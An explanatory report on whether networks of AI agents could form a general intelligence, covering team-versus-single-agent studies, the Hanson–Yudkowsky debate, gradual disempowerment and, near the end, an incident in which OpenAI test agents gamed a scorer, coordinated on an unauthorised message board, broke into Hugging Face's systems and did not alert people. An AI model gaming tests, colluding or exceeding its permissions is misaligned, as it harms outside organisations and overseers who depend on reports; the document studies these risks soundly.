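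METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the original premise has weakened a lot in a year, at least for tasks that a computer can check.

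The update also included tasks that need judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the view that no single model can yet do everything people do. They make a patchwork AGI more likely only if some other agent in the network has the judgment that the leading models lack.

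In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart exaggerates what single agents can do. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks on real work. He writes that the length of task AI could complete with 80 percent success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to the need for test tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real jobs. The judgment results fit his explanation. If he is right, teams of agents have more work left to do than the table suggests, though they would face the same mess.

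### Training, instructions and tools

Agents can complement each other because developers trained them differently, or only because their builders gave them different instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues expect both. They also see an advantage in networks whose agents are all copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But using copies limits how much the agents can complement each other, since any copy could do what the others do if it had the same instructions and tools.

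In the financial example, a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code might well be able to write the report. If the four agents were copies of one model, the network would pass the test only because nobody had given any one of them all the tools.

Most working agent teams are of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a research project and starts several "subagents" to search at the same time. In Anthropic's test, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and all the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. Each subagent had its own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can take into account at once). It could read a great deal and send back only the important parts.

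Agents given different instructions sometimes do the same work. When the lead agent in an early version of one multi-agent system gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed automatically designed teams of agents and found that the assigned roles were often redundant.

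Most of the controlled comparisons below also use the same model for every agent in a team. They are good evidence about whether dividing the work helps, but weaker evidence about whether differently trained specialists would complement each other. They also don't test the claim about cost, because a business can save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model without agents working together.

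### Which tasks suit a team

Anthropic reported that its team of research agents did 90.2 percent better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. For example, both had to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the list among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

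The team also read and wrote far more text. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams used about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80 percent of the variation in results. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. It also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 was a bigger improvement than doubling the older model's token budget. It advised against teams for most coding, because the parts of a coding job depend too much on each other.

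Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, compared single agents with teams more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of task, model and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions and tools the same and gave each team the same total step limit as a single agent. In the four team designs, agents either worked separately while a program joined their answers, took direction from an orchestrator, discussed the problem as equals, or took direction from an orchestrator while also messaging each other directly.

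| Task | Single agent's average score | Best team's average score | Design of the best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 percent | 63 percent | Orchestrator |
| Web research | 32 percent | 35 percent | Discussion |
| Office tasks | 63 percent | 66 percent | Discussion |
| Fixing software | 52 percent | 51 percent | Orchestrator and messages |
| Command-line tasks | 34 percent | 35 percent | Separate work |
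| Planning in Minecraft | 57 percent | 35 percent | Orchestrator and messages |

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but individual results varied greatly. The financial result is close to the patchwork example. The orchestrator assigned one agent to regulation and news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on operations, and all three could work at once.

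The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to make objects in the right order. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Agents that worked separately did worst on these tasks, averaging 17 percent.

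Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A strong agent leaves little for others to fix, and coordination uses up part of the budget. They offered this threshold as a practical rule. A formula they fitted to their results correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the held-out combinations.

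Errors also spread more easily in some designs. Agents that worked separately failed on 63 percent of tasks on average, compared with 53 percent for single agents. The paper also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a team with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens agents use. They don't measure the increase in wrong answers. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

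The gain on the financial task is probably the best evidence for the patchwork hypothesis, but some of it may come from the teams taking more turns. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents, so they could look at more filings.

### Teams on the same budget

Several groups have since tried to hold the budget equal more strictly. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the tokens that models could spend on reasoning before answering, and compared a single agent with five kinds of team on four models. Each question required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person and then a fact about that person's birthplace. With 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29 percent correct and two debating agents averaged 37 percent. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39 percent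 and the debaters 38 percent. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

They give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to each other. The agents write M from the material in C, and summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In the notation of information theory,

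I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. With the same reasoning budget, an ideal single agent that sees C should therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on M.

Real models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text or get distracted by irrelevant material, so a team of agents that filters the text could do better than one agent that reads all of it. This may be part of why Anthropic's team of agents did so well on a question that involved hundreds of people.

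The argument also assumes that one agent could see everything. Suppose three companies each have an agent, each agent has seen the result of one secret coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results doesn't help an agent answer, but knowing all three gives the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses a version of this example to show when communication can add information. So a network whose members hold private information and are willing to share it can pass the patchwork test even if no member is more skilful than the rest.

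Agents that are willing to share information can still fail to combine it. In an experiment with an open-weight model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence and let them debate a question with four possible answers. Together the agents had all the facts, but they did worse than they would have by guessing. A more capable model might do better.

### Extra attempts that look like teamwork

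Much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from trying more than once. If five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, they have made five attempts before any discussion, so comparing them with one agent that answers once isn't fair. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an earlier study of this kind of debate, covering 14 combinations of model and test. One agent answering once was right 67.0 percent of the time, and the debating teams were right 71.5 percent of the time. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, without discussion, was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the discussion undid some of the gain from the extra attempts.

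Even the vote had a smaller budget than the debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the share of one attempt's tokens that the agent writes itself. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, r is one half and the debate costs as much as 20 separate attempts. A vote with the same budget would therefore count 20 answers and not five.

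Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies that covered 516 team designs in total. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single agent that answered once. When the single agent could make several attempts, the team's advantage disappeared in 53 of these comparisons but remained in the other 70, so repeated attempts don't explain all of the teams' wins. But across all the comparisons with several attempts or a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents on average.

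A simple model shows how discussion can make good agents worse. Suppose in each round a wrong agent has a 30 percent chance of becoming right, and a right agent has a 20 percent chance of being talked out of its answer. After one round, agents that start at 40 percent accuracy reach 50 percent, while agents that start at 80 percent drop to 70 percent. With more rounds, both groups approach 60 percent, which is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2). This may be one reason the Google-led study found that teams help weak agents and hurt strong ones. The model assumes that an agent is equally easy to persuade whether one or all of its partners disagree with it, which is unlikely.

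### Teams that people design and teams that software designs

A patchwork AGI might appear without anybody designing it, so it matters how well agents organise themselves. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that automatically assemble a team of agents for each kind of problem, using hard mathematics and science questions, software repairs and web research. They compared these teams with a single model that was asked each question five times, taking the majority answer. The single model usually did as well or better, and the teams cost up to ten times as much. The teams brought a significant gain only on the hardest mathematics, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single GPT-5 agent with majority voting also reliably beat the most elaborate teams built from the older GPT-4o, while using less than half as many tokens.

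They then wrote 588 problems to suit teams. Each contains a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and the task is to find which investor would be first or last to reach a target profit or loss. The automatic teams still did worse than five votes. But a team the researchers designed by hand did better for its cost, except when it ran on GPT-4o. In that team, one agent worked out the structure of the problem, others looked up prices and calculated profits for each investor at the same time, and an ordinary computer program directed them and compared the results.

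Teams of agents can help when the work divides cleanly and someone who understands the problem divides it. That gives some support to Drexler's idea that people would arrange services deliberately. It gives less support to the idea that general ability will appear on its own in a network, though better models might also get better at organising each other.

In customer service, even a human-designed team did worse than a single agent. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) used simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy, all running on the same model. Each team could use four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. Across about 7,950 conversations with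 six models, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule, which predicts that a team should help when a single agent scores below 45 percent. In the two cases where the single agent was clearly below that level, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. When they removed the token limit in three cases with weak single agents, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. They couldn't tell whether stronger agents lose more from teamwork. They noted that luck can create this impression, because a single agent that scores well by chance makes its team look worse by comparison.

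Their team of agents had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator couldn't see the list of tools that the database agent used, so only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. A fix raised this to 72 percent in a small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with it. The result is therefore weak evidence against well-designed teams, but better evidence about what can happen when agents know little about each other's tools, as agents with different owners often would.

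Smaller comparisons mostly agree that a team of agents uses more resources than a single agent for little gain. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), improving one agent's instructions raised the average score by 0.097. Adding a planner and a critic raised it by another 0.015, which wasn't significant, and took 79 percent more calls to the model. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a separate planner helped weaker models modestly but made the work more expensive. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent took about 40 seconds to explain why a test had failed, and a team took about 130.

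Teams of agents, like teams of people, also become less efficient past a certain size. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

One of these experiments comes close to the patchwork test. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a single agent running on GPT-5-mini and teams of three sizes each tried 89 tasks three times. The single agent solved 38 tasks at least once, the medium-sized team 47 and the large team 39. Together, the teams solved 16 tasks that the single agent never solved. But each system succeeded on all three tries at fewer than half of the tasks it solved, so the teams didn't solve them routinely. With more attempts, the single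 agent might also have solved some of the 16.

### Protocols and marketplaces

In all these experiments, one builder chose the agents and connected them. A patchwork AGI would more likely involve agents with different owners, which would need a common way to find and use each other. Tomašev and colleagues think standards for this may matter as much for general ability as the skills of individual agents, and they point to two. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers describe what they can do and send each other tasks.

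MCP and A2A are different kinds of evidence for a patchwork. An agent that uses MCP to look something up in another company's database is using a tool, as a person does when visiting a website. A network of agents that hire each other needs something more like A2A. So even if nearly every company used MCP, most agents might still work alone.

A shared protocol also doesn't guarantee that agents understand what they are connecting to. Anthropic found that the descriptions of tools available through MCP varied widely in quality, and that a bad one could send an agent in completely the wrong direction. The company had a Claude agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. This improvement takes little effort, and a tool's owner could publish it for everyone, which is the kind of sharing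 Hanson expected common standards to make easier.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces a simulated market for studying how AI agents trade, which Microsoft has made open source. Agents representing customers search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate and then pay, while agents representing businesses respond. Researchers fill the market with invented customers and firms, and can then measure how much both sides gain from trading, compare this with ideal behaviour, and see how easily someone can manipulate the agents. A simulation like this can reveal weaknesses before real money is involved, but it can't show how often agents with different owners already trade.

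Real trade between agents could lag years behind the protocols. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents to electricity and information technology, where firms first had to reorganise and measured productivity fell before it rose. If connecting an agent to another company's systems stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will appear in it slowly. If the cost falls to almost nothing, they think the agent economy could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

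### Counting models, copies and companies

Whether a network is one system or many depends on what we count. A bank that wants the financial report from the example could arrange the four agents in several ways.

| Arrangement | Trained models | Running agents | Companies that build the agents | Companies that supply the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank builds all four agents on one model | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
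| The bank and three other firms each build an agent on the same model | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The four firms use models from four developers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The report might look the same in every case. In the first arrangement, the skill comes from one model and the bank controls the whole process. In the second, four companies compete and trade, much as Hanson expected, but all depend on one developer. Only the third could have agents that learned different things in training, as they would in the strongest version of the patchwork hypothesis.

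Only a handful of companies train today's leading AI models, and each model can attempt nearly any task. At the level of trained models, general ability does come in single systems, as Yudkowsky expected, but several companies have such a system.

The number of running copies is far larger, and it changes from minute to minute. Anthropic's research product usually starts three to five subagents for a request and may use more than ten for a complicated one. If 10,000 people made requests at the same time, each using a lead agent and four subagents, 50,000 agents would be running. In Anthropic's test setup, they would all run on two trained models. Running more copies gets more work done at once, which matters a great deal for how fast AI could speed up research, but it doesn't add skills the model lacks, and the copies tend to share its blind spots.

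Many more companies build products on these models than train them. A bank, a shop or a software firm can rent access to a model and write instructions and tools for it, which takes far less money than training one. At this level, AI already looks like an economy of many competing sellers. But in the second arrangement in the table, if the developer replaced the shared model, all four companies' agents could start behaving differently at once, even though the companies had changed nothing.

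## Whether a world of many AIs would protect people

Many competing AIs could together treat people badly without any one of them being in charge, although such a world might seem safer for people than one with a single AI in charge. In December 2008, in the post that began to wrap up his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson explained why he expected people to be safe.

### Hanson's argument from law and property

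Evolution gave people ways to bond with partners and small groups, which don't help much among billions of strangers. Hanson thought that people cooperate on the largest scales for other reasons. They dislike risk, their aims conflict mostly over resources that a fight would destroy, and they have institutions such as property rights to enforce deals that benefit both sides. He expected the same to hold for ems and for other AIs. His argument goes roughly like this:

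1. AIs would have disputes with each other and would need law and property to settle them peacefully.
2. The same law and property would protect people.
3. Killing or robbing people would endanger those institutions, so AIs would leave people alone even if they got nothing else from them.
4. Liability would make developers careful about which AIs they built in the first place.

Hanson compared AIs to pit bulls, which he thought people should be allowed to raise only if they could pay for any harm to the neighbours. AI developers would similarly have to show that they could pay for plausible damage, perhaps through insurance. Developers and insurers who feared such damage would test for it and slow development if necessary. If developers feared that one of them would get too far ahead, they could buy shares in each other or agree to share information.

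AIs with different goals would probably need some way to settle disputes, but it is less clear that they would have to include people in it. European settlers in North America had courts that enforced contracts and land titles among themselves, and those courts survived even though the settlers were taking land from Native Americans.

Hanson's argument is stronger if no clear line separates people from AIs. Suppose the most productive AIs propose taking the property of anyone whose output falls below some level. An older AI just above that level would expect to fall below it when better models arrive, so it would have a reason to defend everyone's property, including people's. If even the weakest AI were far more productive than any person, the AIs could draw the line between themselves and people, and few AIs would see that as a threat to their own property.

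Yudkowsky replied that people keep their agreements partly because evolution gave them a sense of honour. Without it, he thought, the economy would fall apart or need far more policing. He gave the example of failed states where police stop buses to collect bribes from the passengers, and said that police with no restraint would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies. AIs might have no such feelings about people, and he thought it would then be a "trivial coordination problem" for them to cut slow, defenceless people out of the system, which would benefit every AI.

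Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. He argued that completely selfish people would have to put more resources into cooperating within small groups, but that large-scale cooperation would be just as easy because it already depends on institutions. He thought it would be very hard for AIs to agree to exterminate people while preserving the institutions that kept the peace among the AIs. He also asked why anyone should assume that an AI is completely selfish just because nobody designed it to be friendly.

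### When trade with people stops paying

People might also be safe because AIs would gain from trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Each specializes in its comparative advantage, the work for which it gives up less of other goods than the other party would.

Suppose an AI can write 60 reports or check six building plans in an hour, and a person can write one report or check one plan in a day. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to check a plan, while the person could write only one in the time they take to check one. If the AI gives the person five reports for each plan the person checks, the AI ends up with five more reports than if it had checked the plan itself, and the person gets five reports instead of one.

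Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought dealing with people would often cost more than they produced. In the example, suppose the AI has to spend a minute explaining each job and checking the result. It could have produced one report in that minute, so it still gains four. Then suppose the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs. If it checks a plan itself, it still gives up ten reports. But the person can't listen any faster, so the AI now also gives up ten reports during the minute it spends on them. Delegating the job therefore saves the AI nothing, even before it pays the person.

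This example assumes that the AI has to give the person its full attention. It could instead assign a small model that is cheap to run to talk to the person, and the cost would depend on how much computing power the conversation used. But the AI would still have to find the person's mistakes, and Yudkowsky expected people's answers to be slow and often wrong.

Even if people gain from trade, they might not gain enough to live on. In the original example, both sides gain at any price between one report and nine. If the price is two reports and a day's food costs three, the person gains by trading but can't live on the proceeds. Shulman made a related argument to Hanson, that once people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive, a ruthless group loses its selfish reason for sparing them, which is that it can trade with them or tax them.

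Yudkowsky also thought people would fall behind even if AIs shared every improvement with each other. He expected improvements to be much harder to apply to an em than to another AI, because nobody designed the human brain for upgrades. Applying them to a living brain would be almost impossible. People would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't use new technology.

This comparison is too strong, because people who can't install a better algorithm in their own heads can still pay for an AI that uses it. But if AIs do nearly all the work, most people will have to get the money for that from property or the government, so their safety depends on the institutions in Hanson's argument.

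### Shulman on what ems would do

Shulman tested this argument in the scenario Hanson preferred, in which ems do nearly all the work and people live off their investments. Companies copy the most productive ems until wages barely cover the cost of running them. Because copying a trained em costs much less than training another, employers train one and replace its untrained competitors with copies of it.

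Shulman imagined millions of copies of an em, or brain emulation, of a programmer called Alice working in one of Google's data centres. A new programming language arrives, and copies of another em, Bob, do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for the computers they run on, so they die. He asked whether millions of copies that know each other well would accept this or would use politics and violence to get money from the owners. Many other ems would expect the same to happen to them soon and might help the Alices.

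He concluded that owners would lose their property unless they could rely on ems to accept death. If they could make ems that obedient, somebody could also use a population of them to take over the world. In either case, the safe world of many competing ems wouldn't last.

An outcome between these two is possible. Many tenants today obey a court that evicts them but would refuse to help overthrow the government. However, few tenants die because of an eviction, so ems would have much more reason to resist. Hanson wanted ems to be free and to rent or borrow their bodies, and he thought people would authorise copies only if they expected the copies to have lives worth living. That makes the arrangement fairer at the start, but we still don't know what an em would do if it couldn't pay its rent.

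Shulman also expected that the first project to develop cheap ems would run more copies of its own engineers instead of hiring outsiders, so its workforce would consist largely of near-identical minds. Hanson doubted that copies would stick together well enough to form strong cartels. He pointed out that twins fight and that people with the same ideology split into factions.

Hanson called the fear of war between ems and people unfounded. Shulman replied that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved killing and robbing a minority that was richer than average. James Miller added that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable, and that it might be profitable in a world of ems. Hanson agreed that war can be profitable, but thought nobody had shown that it would be in this scenario.

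### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a war or a plan. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies replacing their managers with AI one by one. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and nobody fully understands what they are doing. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch argued that competition, rather than any particular AI, produces this result, because if one company refused to automate, another would take its place.

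Small differences in growth would be enough to start this process. Suppose two groups of companies begin at the same size, one run by people and growing 10 percent a year, the other automated and growing 15 percent. After 30 years, the companies run by people have grown to about 17 times their original size but make up only about a fifth of the total. People may be much richer in this example even as their share falls. Their smaller share becomes dangerous if the automated companies can outbid them for land, energy or political influence.

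Christiano disagreed with Critch about the cause of the disaster in Critch's story. He blamed it mainly on the AIs not serving their owners. AIs that really did what their owners wanted would, he thought, warn them about where things were heading and help them agree on a way to stop it. This is a good reply if the owners want to stop and can make a deal. It's weaker if each owner would rather take the profits while the others hold back, because an obedient AI would help its owner do that.

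In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps. In the fifth, AIs that seek power against their makers' wishes gain enough of it in total to disempower nearly everyone for good. They needn't cooperate or share a goal, because each could take a little power that people never get back. He gave this step a 40 percent chance if the first four had already happened, which implies a better than even chance that something would stop the AIs in time. People could learn from early, smaller failures. The AIs might also get in each other's way, though that protects people only if the AIs' fights leave people's own resources intact.

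In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence without a sudden jump in what AI can do or openly hostile AIs. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, this incentive weakens, and people's remaining influence depends on laws and habits they may no longer be able to defend. For example, a government that gets most of its taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would require extensive regulation and international coordination, and new research.

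*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar scenario as a chain of events in which AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. It classifies the danger as unintentional and involving many agents. Because no single agent is to blame, much of the protection has to come after companies deploy the AI, for example by making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

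The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that a slow loss of power gives people time to respond. While people still have votes and legal power, they can tax automated companies and give everyone a share of the income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that improvement by cutting the spending and political support that AI companies rely on. But the reply depends on people recognising the problem early, and rising incomes could hide it for a long time.

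### How OpenAI's agents acted together

These arguments concern AIs much more capable than today's, but one incident shows how large numbers of current agents behave when they can talk to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

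OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

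| What the agents did | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Started the hacking test | Tens of thousands |
| Used an unauthorised message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Considered alerting people, in about 1,300 transcripts | 3 to 6 |
| Tried to alert people | None found |

Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and came across signs of other agents, and one of them started the message board. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents therefore had a common problem. They mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and many thought Hugging Face might have the answer.

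The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents marked shared resources with an owner, told each other to hold off or stop, and vetoed each other's plans. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

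The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. But in another case, an agent found that a shared file was missing and its owner wasn't responding. It announced a countdown, waited for a veto, then replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

These rules fit Hanson's expectation that AIs would need institutions to avoid getting in each other's way. But the agents created their own institutions within days, and those did not protect Hugging Face. This is limited evidence against Hanson, because the agents had no property or wealth to lose if human law broke down.

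The agents also helped each other. Each had its own task, but most shared what they found even when it didn't help them, and some volunteered for experiments that could end their own run and make them fail. Others pressured agents to take part when those agents had little time left. The investigators found very few explicit trades and noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing.

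This is weak evidence against Hanson's doubt that copies would stick together. Members of a cartel are tempted to cheat because one member's gain is another's loss. On the board, one agent's success did not hurt the others, and nobody has shown that these copies would have cooperated as readily if only ten of them could pass.

The agents may cooperate because of how OpenAI trained them, rather than from a natural loyalty among copies. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to unofficial channels, where training sometimes rewarded it. Agents had used a similar message board during training in May, and sharing things they weren't supposed to became more common over one training run.

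### Whether the agents checked each other

A world of many AIs would be safer if AIs noticed and reported each other's misconduct. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, they often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

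A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the email manipulative, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. Some agents considered telling people, but none did. Some said that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the board instead.

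Because most of the transcripts were extremely long, the investigators also had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The copies often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One copy described a malicious submission without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they didn't notice any lies. Some of the numbers here, such as how many agents considered alerting people, depend on this analysis and could be somewhat wrong.

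OpenAI reports better results from a model whose only job is to review other agents' actions. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. In a separate evaluation, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so they probably show the reviewer at its best.

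The contrast fits Drexler's view that AIs are less likely to collude if they have different roles and no memory of earlier dealings. The agents on the board had similar roles and a lasting record of what they had done for each other. The reviewer had a separate role and wasn't part of their discussions. An economy with many AIs doesn't automatically include such reviewers; somebody has to pay for them and give them the power to block an action.

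### Liability after the break-in

The incident also bears on Hanson's claim that developers would test for harm and slow down when they found it. OpenAI had several warnings. In May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a shared service and shut it down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on a new message board the next day.

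OpenAI has since restricted network access, strengthened its monitoring and acknowledged that some early signs could have led it to act sooner. But legal responsibility remains unclear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was behind the break-in. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

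Liability works best for harm of this size, where one company can identify another and ask it to pay. It works much less well for a catastrophe, partly because a developer can't lose more than it has. If a developer with $500 billion in assets takes a 1 percent risk of causing $50 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion. Insurance helps only if insurers can pay the full amount, and nobody can compensate people after an extinction. In Critch's story, it would also be hard to decide whom to sue.

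### Rival AIs with different owners

One developer had trained both models in the incident and assigned all the agents their tasks. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked with copies of the internal model, so cooperation didn't require identical models. But the agents had similar training and the same kind of impossible task, and nobody had told them to compete.

METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. This suggests the behavior isn't unique to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show that agents from different companies have worked together against their owners' wishes.

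Companies with competing interests could have a strong reason to catch misconduct by each other's AIs. For example, a bank could reward its AI for reporting fraud by a supplier's AI. The two AIs might still help each other if both had learned to cooperate with any agent they met, or if both stood to gain by fooling an automatic checker. Researchers could test this by putting agents from different developers on a shared message board, giving them competing goals and a way to report misconduct, and varying how much each could gain by colluding.
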